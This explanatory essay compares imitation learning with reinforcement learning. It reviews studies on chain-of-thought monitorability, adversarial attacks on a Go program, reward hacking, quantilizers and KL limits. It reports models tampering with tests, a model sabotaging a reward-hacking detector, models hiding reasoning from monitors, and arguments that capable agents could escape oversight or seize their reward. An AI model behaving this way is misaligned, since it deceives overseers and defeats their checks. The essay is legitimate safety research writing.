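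A chain of thought is legible if a reader can follow it, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually arrived at its answer. It can be either without being the other. For example, if a maths question accidentally includes the solution in a footnote, a model might copy the solution and write a neat derivation that never mentions the footnote. That derivation would be legible but unfaithful. R1-Zero's mixture of languages may have been an accurate record of its working even though few people could read it. The language reward made the text more legible, but it didn't measure whether the text became more or less faithful.

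Faithfulness is hard to test because researchers can't look up how a network reached its answer. Many instead measure monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* divides this into legibility and coverage, where coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Another language model scores both, which takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training. A high score still doesn't prove faithfulness, since the neat derivation in the footnote example would get full marks.

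In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models to maximise the mutual information between their chain of thought and their output, a measure of how much you learn about one from seeing the other. The measure is zero if the model would give the same range of outputs whatever it had written in its chain of thought. The training restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose reasoning had been deliberately damaged. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in undamaged models. In principle, a private code could carry as much information as plain English, so this measure needs to be used alongside a test with actual readers.

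### Is reinforcement learning to blame?

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often, and that the monitoring findings came largely from tests that told the model to avoid detection. The decline therefore raises doubts about how much developers can rely on monitoring, but it isn't evidence that Astra behaves worse.

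The comparison between the two models can't show that RL caused the decline, because OpenAI says it changed the composition of the pretraining data as well as how it grades answers during RL. Fortune (2026) also covered reports that Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. The safety experts it quotes didn't necessarily blame this design for Astra's decline. They worried more that other companies would adopt it and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

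Smaller experiments say more about causes. The DeepSeek test shows that legibility can fall during RL when the reward ignores it, although it measured only the mixing of languages. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies another route, in which the reward doesn't measure what the developers really want. A model may then earn more by doing something other than the stated task, and its written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what it does. The paper also lists several other suspected causes:

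- Developers penalise reasoning that a monitor has flagged, which may teach the model to leave such reasoning out.
- The chain of thought accidentally reaches the system that grades the answers.
- The model does more of its reasoning internally.
- The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so rewards for one can change the other.

All but the third describe ways a reward can put pressure on the reasoning, so they connect the decline to RL, though they concern what developers reward more than RL itself. Anwar and colleagues add causes that don't require RL, including training on artificial documents that affects how the model reasons elsewhere. SFT can also teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to people but has little to do with its answer. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train one copy of a model with RL and another on example answers, bring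 both to the same accuracy, and compare how well monitors could follow their reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1's training shows how easily rewards can put pressure on a model's reasoning. For helpfulness, Guo and colleagues scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning behind it. For safety, they scored the whole response, including the reasoning. This could train the model to avoid harmful thoughts or just to avoid writing them down. The paper doesn't report which happened.

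Many developers now try to keep rewards away from the chain of thought for this reason. Anwar and colleagues propose going further by adding a separate training stage for monitorability, and *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) applies both SFT and RL to the same goal. If the monitor used in training is easy to fool, the model may learn to satisfy it instead of showing its reasoning, so developers would need to test the model with monitors not used in training.

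## Which approach is more reliable in situations it was not trained for?

A system that clones demonstrations is least reliable in situations they don't cover. A system trained by reinforcement learning (RL) is unreliable in situations it didn't encounter in training, and also where the reward differs from what its designers wanted. Which approach looks better therefore depends on the situations researchers test. In one large driving study, RL did better than cloning in dangerous scenes and worse in ordinary ones. In Go, one of the strongest self-taught programs loses to a trick that novices can easily learn to defend against.

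### Ordinary and dangerous traffic

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) at Waymo used more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second scenes. To find dangerous scenes, they trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's driving programs would have a collision or near miss if it drove the scene again in simulation. They then tested new policies on the 1% of scenes with the highest predicted risk and on a set of unselected scenes.

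They compared plain cloning, RL alone, a combination of the two, and a form of imitation that practises in the simulator and so learns from the situations its own driving leads to. The combination maximises

expected total reward + λ · average of log π(a | s) over the demonstrations.

The demonstrations and the reward both guide the policy in familiar scenes, but in unfamiliar ones the demonstrations offer little guidance and the policy relies mainly on the reward. The reward covers only safety. A car loses points when it comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, so a car 0.4 metres from a parked van gets −0.6. The policy has to learn everything else, including how to handle lanes and red lights, from the demonstrations.

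The table shows how often each policy hit something or left the road.

| Method | Trained on all scenes, tested on riskiest 1% | Trained on all scenes, tested on unselected scenes | Trained on riskiest 10%, tested on riskiest 1% | Trained on riskiest 10%, tested on unselected scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 9.7% | 4.4% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Imitation with practice | 7.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
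| RL alone | 5.3% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| Combination | 3.7% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

After training on all scenes, cloning failed almost twice as often as RL in the riskiest scenes, but RL failed about one and a half times as often as cloning in unselected ones. The combination did best in the riskiest scenes. It failed 38% less often than the imitator that had practised, which is the figure Lu and colleagues highlight, and 55% less often than plain cloning. In unselected scenes, however, the imitator that had practised failed least often.

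The choice of demonstrations also mattered. Cloning did much better in the riskiest scenes after training on only the riskiest 10%, although that set was about a sixteenth the size of the full one. When it trained on only the riskiest 1%, its failure rate rose again, to 7.7%, presumably because 40,000 scenes were too few.

RL had a low failure rate in dangerous scenes, but on its own it covered only 71–78% of the distance the human driver covered, and it swerved and accelerated abruptly. The combined policy covered 88% after training on the riskiest 10%, while both imitators covered more than 96%. A car that travels less far has fewer chances to hit something, so the shorter distances may explain part of the difference in safety. Adding a small reward for progress took the combined policy considerably further without making it much less safe.

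Lu and colleagues also sorted 80 failures by type, 40 from the combined policy and 40 from the imitator that had practised. The imitator clipped an object in 16 of its failures and left the road in 8, compared with 8 and 2 for the combined policy. The imitator had no explicit penalty for collisions, so a path that just touched a parked car could count as almost perfect imitation. But the combined policy, whose reward did not include lanes, strayed into a wrong lane in 7 of its failures, while the imitator never did. In another 15 of the combined policy's failures, a recorded vehicle, which couldn't react, drove into its car.

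The riskiest scenes were uncommon in the training data but did appear in it, so the study is better evidence about rare situations than about entirely new ones.

### A careful learner and a fast teacher

*Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020) compared the methods on Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game in which a car has to cross a grid without hitting a wall. On each turn, the driver can change the car's speed by one square in each direction. The road is wet, so one time in ten the change doesn't happen. The demonstrations came from a planning program that finds a route with the fewest steps. The RL agent got 100 points for reaching the goal and −50 for a crash, discounted by 1% per step.

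Every agent reached the goal from a standing start on a dry road. On the wet road, RL succeeded more than 1.5 times as often as DAgger, in which the expert also labels situations that the clone gets into. DAgger did better than plain cloning. However, the plain clone chose the planner's optimal action more often than the other two agents, and RL took the most steps to reach the goal.

This is possible because the fastest route runs close to the walls. If that route takes 15 steps and a wider one takes 20, a driver who never slips earns about 86 points on the fast route and 82 on the wide one. But if the learner crashes 10% of the time on the fast route and 2% on the wide one, it averages about 73 points on the fast route and 79 on the wide one. RL can discover that the wide route is better for a driver that makes as many mistakes as it does, while the clone learns a route that suits the planner.

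The experiment doesn't show that copying people is equally risky, since a human driver would probably leave more room near a wall. The planner's driving was also a poor example for a wet road, because the planner only minimised the number of steps. RL also trained on 100,000 whole games, while the clone trained on about 100,000 single decisions.

When Gros and colleagues placed the cars at random points on the map, the RL agent was more likely than the clone to choose actions that made a crash unavoidable. They suspect that the RL agent usually avoids the positions where it would make such mistakes. This would not protect it if something pushed it into one of those positions.

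### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It used KataGo's network to predict their replies.

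The first attacker found positions where KataGo, playing without search, passes too early and so ends the game while it is behind. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a simple passing rule and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness. The new attacker sets up a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

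The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 search simulations per move, which is enough for it to beat any human. With 10 million simulations, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. In five lost positions, Wang and colleagues let KataGo run a billion simulations, and it chose a losing move in all five.

The attacker still ranked at about the level of a novice in over 2,300 public games of Go on the KGS server. Training it took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, so the weakness was not easy to find. Once it was known, however, a person could easily exploit it without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest program on KGS, a version of KataGo. According to *Human games*, the attack also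 captured the ring in the fifteenth game, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone.

Self-play did not bring KataGo close enough to an unexploitable strategy, and the same was true of DORA in two-player Diplomacy. KataGo's games against itself presumably included very few large rings of stones.

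### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developers then started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. It soon stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later trained new attackers against this version and against two other defences. One was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The other was a Go program built on a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network.

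| Defended program | New attack | Simulations per move | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two "gift" stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
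| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

A new attack, the "gift", gets KataGo to give away two stones as if it could win them back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Most of the other attacks are variations on the ring and look much alike to a person. The defended programs had learned to handle particular rings without learning what those rings have in common.

The defences did make attacks take more computing power. After the nine rounds, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

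KataGo's training on blind spots continued through 2025, according to *Extra Networks*, its page of specially trained versions. The page also warns that a very small network may be unusually weak with very large groups, "more than neural nets in Go already are". The official networks also start to play nonsensically on boards with sides of more than 30 points, while a version trained on large boards plays them well. In April 2026, KataGo added a strong new network to its training run, but no published test seems to show whether it can resist a newly trained attacker. Every version that Tseng and colleagues tested up to 2024 failed to do so.

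### Would human games have helped?

These results alone don't show that learning from scratch caused the weakness. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suspected that the convolutional network was the cause. A group of stones survives as long as it has liberties, the empty points next to it. A convolutional network passes information only between nearby points at each layer, so it might count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. In a ring of stones, the total returns to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties twice. The transformer was used to test this idea because it can relate distant parts of the board directly. It still lost, so Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause, though they also allow that the problem may lie in deep learning generally.

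A program that had learned from human games would be a better test. If it had the same weakness, learning from scratch could not be the whole explanation. The available cases are unclear:

- People have used the ring attack successfully against FineArt, a program by the Chinese company Tencent. But FineArt is closed-source, so outsiders can't check how much human data its current version uses.
- Tseng and colleagues cite a mixed convolutional and transformer network that was trained on recorded games instead of by self-play. It handled ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but still got some wrong. They don't make clear whether its games came from people or from other programs, which could have passed on their own blind spot.
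- KataGo released a network in July 2024 that learned to predict the moves of human players of all ranks. Nobody seems to have published a test of it on ring positions.

Still, human games might not help much. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary by the researchers behind the attack, notes that these positions rarely occur in human games. A person can handle a ring of stones without having seen many, because the capture rule is the same for any shape. A network that only predicts moves is trained on the moves but not on that reasoning, so it could have the same weakness as KataGo.

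### When the reward is wrong, and when the goal is

KataGo was rewarded for winning, which was what its designers wanted. Some other learners earn reward in ways their designers didn't intend, which is called reward gaming or reward hacking. Clark and Amodei of OpenAI described the classic example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, ran into other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

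A model trained to imitate human players would have raced, even if badly. This failure can also occur in familiar situations. The boat circled during training, where anyone watching could see it, but a rarer loophole may not show up until after release.

A system trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. CoinRun is a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. This failure, in which a system keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralisation. It happened because "get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same reward in every training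 level, so training did not favour the intended goal.

Demonstrations from the same levels would have been just as ambiguous, because every recorded player would also have run to the right. A clone trained on them could have made the same mistake, much as a network can learn to brake when the dashboard light comes on. The remedy is also similar for both methods. The failure became much less common when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

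### Cheating by language models

Language models trained to program by reinforcement learning (RL) can game the tests that check their code, for example by making the test program exit early and report success. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how learning to cheat this way affects a model's behaviour in other situations. They gave a pretrained model information about such cheats, partly through artificial documents, then trained it by RL on real programming tasks where the cheats worked.

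Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the team asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but much of the bad behaviour remained when it worked by itself on longer tasks, which the training had not covered.

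One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was the same with and without this instruction, so reward alone can't explain why cheating led to wider misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that the instruction broke this association.

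Cheating also makes abilities harder to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR found that its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. For example, suppose that a model completes 40 of 100 four-hour tasks honestly and passes another 20 by tampering with the tests. Its time horizon is longer than four hours if those 20 count as successes, but shorter if they count as failures.

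Neither result shows that RL alone caused the cheating. These models first learned to imitate a vast amount of human text, which includes many accounts of people cheating, and Anthropic's model also read documents about the particular cheats. RL rewarded cheating, but imitation may have supplied both the methods and the associations. Separating the two effects would require a model that had learned to program at a comparable level without human text, and nobody has one.

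### Faults that copies inherit

A clone can also fail in situations that its demonstrations cover well, because it learns the demonstrators' mistakes along with their skills. Developers sometimes want a clone to reproduce these mistakes so that they can use it to predict human errors. For example, KataGo suggests using its human-trained network in teaching tools, to judge whether somewhat stronger players would probably make the same mistake as the student. If so, the mistake may be less worth reviewing.

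A system that learns by imitating people can repeat their mistakes, which is a defect if its job is to give advice. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, asked language models 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, possibly because they were better at predicting what people write, including the misconceptions. Those models are now old, and later training has changed how models answer, but the result shows that better imitation doesn't necessarily produce better answers.

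Biases carry over in the same way. If the managers in a company's hiring records rejected women more often than equally qualified men, a clone of their decisions will too. Testing it on more of the same records won't reveal the problem, because a clone that reproduces the bias predicts those decisions more accurately than one that doesn't. RL avoids this only if its reward comes from somewhere else, such as how well the people hired went on to do their jobs. If the same managers score the system's choices, their bias enters through the reward instead.

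## Does staying close to human behaviour keep a system safe to oversee?

The main safety argument for imitation is that a system that copies people will copy their faults, which are familiar to its overseers. It is unlikely to do something no person would do, so they know roughly what to expect. A manager can judge an email drafted by such a system much as she would judge a colleague's, because she has seen most of the ways it might go wrong.

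The argument works only if the imitating system stays human-like in unfamiliar situations, where ordinary behavioural cloning is weakest. For example, the driving network ALVINN steered like its teacher until the ditch was on the other side of the road. Researchers have therefore designed imitation methods whose guarantees also cover situations missing from the demonstrations.

### An imitator that asks for help

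Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that asks the demonstrator for help when it is uncertain what she would do. It keeps many candidate models of her and weights each by how well it has predicted her actions so far. At each step, it takes the models with enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

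Suppose two models of how a driver behaves at a junction are still plausible. In one, she waits 90% of the time and pulls out 10%. In the other, she waits 60% and pulls out 40%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it waits 60% of the time, pulls out 10% and asks her the remaining 30%. As her answers rule out one of the models, it asks less often.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout, there is also a limit on how likely it can be with the imitator. This holds for any event, including an accident nobody has thought of. The probability that the imitator asks for help also falls towards zero over time, because the cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum. Earlier guarantees, such as DAgger's, assume that the task restarts, but this one also covers tasks that never do, such as driving a car that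 can't be replaced if it is wrecked.

In the paper's example, an imaginary travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't fit their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of 20 runs.

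The guarantee requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidates. The calculation becomes far too slow to run when the set of candidates is broad enough to be likely to include a real person. Someone also has to be available to answer, and the imitator can't do better than the person it copies.

### Choosing among the better human plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do somewhat better than people while limiting the extra risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. If the most profitable plan would crash the market, a program that maximises profit will always choose it.

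Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks human-like plans by their expected profit and picks one at random from the best fraction q. With q = 0.01, it could generate 1,000 plans that a human trader might make, keep the ten most profitable and choose one of those at random. If D(a) is the probability that a person would choose plan a, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most D(a)/q. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

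expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the person / q.

If one human plan in a million crashes the market, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 will crash it at most once in 10,000 plans. It reaches that limit only if every plan that causes a crash ranks in the top 1% for profit. The designers don't need to anticipate crashes, because the same limit applies to every kind of harm.

A smaller q gives better plans but a weaker limit on harm. If the profits of human plans follow a bell curve, plans from the top 1% are on average 2.7 standard deviations better than a typical one. Plans from the top 0.01% are 4.0 standard deviations better, but harm could increase up to 10,000-fold rather than 100-fold. A risk of one in 10,000 may be acceptable for one decision, but not for a system that makes a million decisions a day.

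The limit also weakens quickly if the system quantilizes one step at a time. Ten steps with q = 0.01 could multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by 100¹⁰, which makes the limit meaningless. To avoid this, the system has to choose among whole plans, which requires knowing how people would act over the whole period. One participant in a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantilizer at all is an open problem.

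### Does predicting people produce a human-like mind?

Both guarantees rely on a good model of what people do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in "Against mimicry" that copying people is a poor aim for a machine whose abilities differ from theirs. The Racetrack clone, for example, copied a route that suited only the planner.

Yudkowsky's "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" (2023) makes a different objection, that predicting people's text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose someone multiplies 89 by 97 and writes "8633 = 89 × 97", with the answer first. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the text from left to right has to factor 8,633. Similarly, a scientist reports the result she saw, while the model has to work out what she would have seen. Because the tasks differ, Yudkowsky would be surprised if a network learned to do its task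 by thinking as people do.

The mathematics of the quantilizer still holds if a model correctly estimates how often people choose each plan, whatever the model's inner workings. But developers can check those estimates only in situations where they have human data. Elsewhere they have to hope that the network generalises as a person would, and Yudkowsky's argument gives them less reason to expect that.

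### How a limit on KL divergence can fail

A more common way to keep a reward-trained system human-like is to anchor it to a clone, as in Diplodocus. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this may not restrain a capable system. The KL penalty makes unlikely actions expensive, but the price rises only with the logarithm of how unlikely they are. If the clone takes an action once in a million times, making it certain costs

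log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

Over a long sequence, harmless changes can add up to as much divergence from human behaviour as one action that a person would almost never take. Moving a choice between two words from 50:50 to 60:40 adds 0.02 nats, so about 690 such changes add up to 13.8 nats. A limit that allows a long answer in a slightly different style therefore also allows one such action. If the penalty has the weight DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, 0.001, the action reduces the reward by at most about 0.014 points, compared with the 1 point given for a correct answer.

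A quantilizer is stricter than a KL limit of the same size. With q = 0.01, its KL divergence from human behaviour is log(100) ≈ 4.6 nats, and it takes an action that humans take one time in a million at most 0.01% of the time. A policy limited only to a KL divergence of 4.6 nats can take that action 38% of the time, because the limit applies to an average over actions. If the divergence is measured in the reverse direction, as in the driving study's penalty, the same limit allows the action 99% of the time.

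The clone's own errors make this worse, because a policy can stay within a fixed distance of the clone without being close to the person. Suppose a person would never empty a client's account, but a nearly perfect clone gives that action a probability of one in a million. A policy that empties the account every time is 13.8 nats from the clone but infinitely far from the person.

Cohen and colleagues prove that more training data hardly helps when the predictor is ideal. This predictor considers every program that could have produced the person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. One of these programs acts like the person until something new happens, and then does whatever earns the most reward. On past data, it makes the same predictions as the program that always acts like the person, so no amount of past data can distinguish them. If the instruction to switch adds 20 bits,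 the predictor gives the switching program about a millionth of the other program's weight, and a policy can make the same switch while diverging from the predictor by only 13.9 nats. A real instruction would probably be much longer, but even 1,000 bits would mean a divergence of only 693 nats, which is less than 0.001 nats per action over a million actions.

Cohen and colleagues also tested the argument on a language model, Mixtral, which played a teacher in a written conversation with a second copy as the student. The teacher's reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive, and it had a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then did the same, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point. The teacher used most of its KL budget in the first few turns. Staying silent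 after that used little more, because the clone itself predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently. Another language model rated the original clone's teaching above the 20-nat version's in 89% of comparisons.

With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the clone would do in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often. Making conversations longer while keeping the same total budget didn't weaken the effect, so they advise developers to watch total KL divergence rather than the average per token. The experiment shows that a policy can use its budget to switch to a simple habit unlike human behaviour. That habit was less serious than what the theory warns of, and anybody who read the conversations would have noticed it.

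Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help as the anchor. If its candidates include the true demonstrator, it never gives an action a higher probability than she would, so a policy within a given KL distance of the anchor is within the same distance of her. The policy therefore can't do anything she would never do. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large network, and they accept that it would limit how far a system could surpass people.

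### Characters learned from human text

Language models are the largest clones anyone has trained, so how human-like they remain after reinforcement learning (RL) is an important test of the case for imitation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that they remain quite human-like. On this view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate the many real and fictional characters in its training text. Post-training, meaning all the later stages, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. You would then predict what an AI assistant will do by asking what that character would do.

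Some of the evidence comes from unexpected effects of training. Models trained to write insecure code can start to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues argue that a malicious character is more likely than a conscientious one to write such code, so the training makes the Assistant more like the malicious character. If the user asks for insecure code during training, the code is evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions, and the wider misbehaviour doesn't appear. Anthropic's remedy for the effects of reward hacking worked the same way.

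Researchers have also found signs of these characters inside OpenAI's GPT-4o, where a pattern of activations became stronger after training of this kind. Strengthening the pattern artificially produced more misbehaviour, and weakening it produced less. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have brought out something the model had already learned from people.

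Marks and colleagues also point to assistants that talk as if human. Claude referred to "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar, and a version that ran a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. This is weaker evidence of what pretraining contributes, because some of the resemblance is deliberate. Anthropic's shorter announcement, *The persona selection model*, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to be conversational and warm.

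If this view is right, dangerous behaviour should come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment, and overseers could look for those traits in a model's behaviour and activations. That would make the model easier to understand, but not necessarily safe, because its training text is full of bad characters. When researchers made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, it then wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the training text.

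The researchers are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. It gave an 88% probability to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The pretrained model behind it usually gave the two results about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's text, so the finished model was no longer just predicting what a user would write.

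Heavier RL could further weaken the link to human characters. A network that learns Go from scratch pursues a goal without drawing on any human character, and Marks and colleagues expect more post-training to give language models more opportunity to develop goals this way. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch between characters until one held the user's attention. None of the characters would have the goal of keeping users engaged, so studying them wouldn't reveal it. Marks and colleagues did not find their view less useful in 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. They describe this as an impression rather than a measurement, and it comes from people who work on the models.

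### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, think AI should rely much less on human data. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton argued in 2019 that the biggest advances come from machines that improve themselves with a lot of computing power and little built-in knowledge. Silver and Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) extends this argument to AI in general. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, reports that they expect the path to superhuman intelligence to be agents that learn from their own experience.

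Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, and its RL algorithm then generated about 100 million more, so the human proofs made up only about a thousandth of the total. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because a computer can check every proof.

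Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to step in, and that systems less dependent on human data might be harder to interpret. But they also see safety advantages. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, and people can correct its reward as problems appear. For instance, a fitness assistant might earn reward for a lower resting heart rate and more steps. If the user complained of exhaustion, the reward could start to count sleep as well. Silver and Sutton argue that the reward of the imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips could likewise change once people showed concern.

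Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of RL agents that have more in common with MuZero than with today's language models. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he strongly disputes that anyone knows how to make such agents obey people or care about them.

Correcting the reward works if people notice the harm in time and the agent doesn't interfere. Both conditions held for the boat that drove in circles during training. A more capable agent might foresee that complaints would lead people to change its reward, and it could earn more under the current reward by preventing the complaints or hiding their cause. Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that a sufficiently capable RL agent would probably recognise an incentive to escape oversight and control its own reward. Nobody has shown this behaviour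 in a system learning freely in the real world, but correcting the reward only after visible harm is a weak safeguard against it.

*Foom & Doom 2*, another post by Byrnes, adds that these failures would become a serious problem again because RL rewards are written in computer code, not natural language. You can tell a language model to make a profit without cheating anybody, and it has learned from human text roughly what that means. With a reward function, someone has to write "without cheating" as code. Developers could have a language model score the agent instead, but then the agent earns reward for whatever persuades that model.

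One reader of Byrnes's post on the Alignment Forum was more hopeful, suggesting that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable systems, because a system that cheats doesn't learn the real task. Safety researchers would get their tools as a by-product. The reader leaned towards this view but was open to changing it. It makes some commercial sense, since customers don't want code that only appears to work. But METR still found cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, so language models have become much more capable without a complete solution.

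Silver left DeepMind and founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, that is committed to reaching superintelligence through RL. In April 2026, it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, calls this the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Silver's comments on safety in the 2025 essay predate the company and don't commit it to any particular safeguard.

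Three of the company's recent hires worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which is an odd precedent for doing without human data because it depended heavily on human games.

### Less RL, or rewards for steps people can judge

One compromise is to use as little RL as possible to reach a given level of ability. RL reinforces any method that works, including ones nobody intended, while imitation favours methods that people have used. But a system trained with less RL may need a more capable underlying model to be equally useful, and that model could itself be a risk. A competitor could also take the same model and add the RL its developers left out. The choice of which behaviour to reward may therefore matter more than the amount of RL. An agent rewarded for profit by any means has far more room for unwanted strategies than one rewarded for work that a person has read and approved.

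Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn this into a training method. Ordinary RL gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA gives it credit only for

immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate, made before the results are known, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

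In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they were thorough, and then for code that passed them. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, but the code passes 100% of the easy ones and only 60% of the thorough ones. Under ordinary RL, easy tests lead to a total reward of 1.9 and thorough tests to 1.5, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on its own reward, which is 0.9 either way, so the model gains nothing by making its later work easier. In the real experiment, the model trained with MONA passed fewer of its own tests than the one trained with ordinary RL, but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

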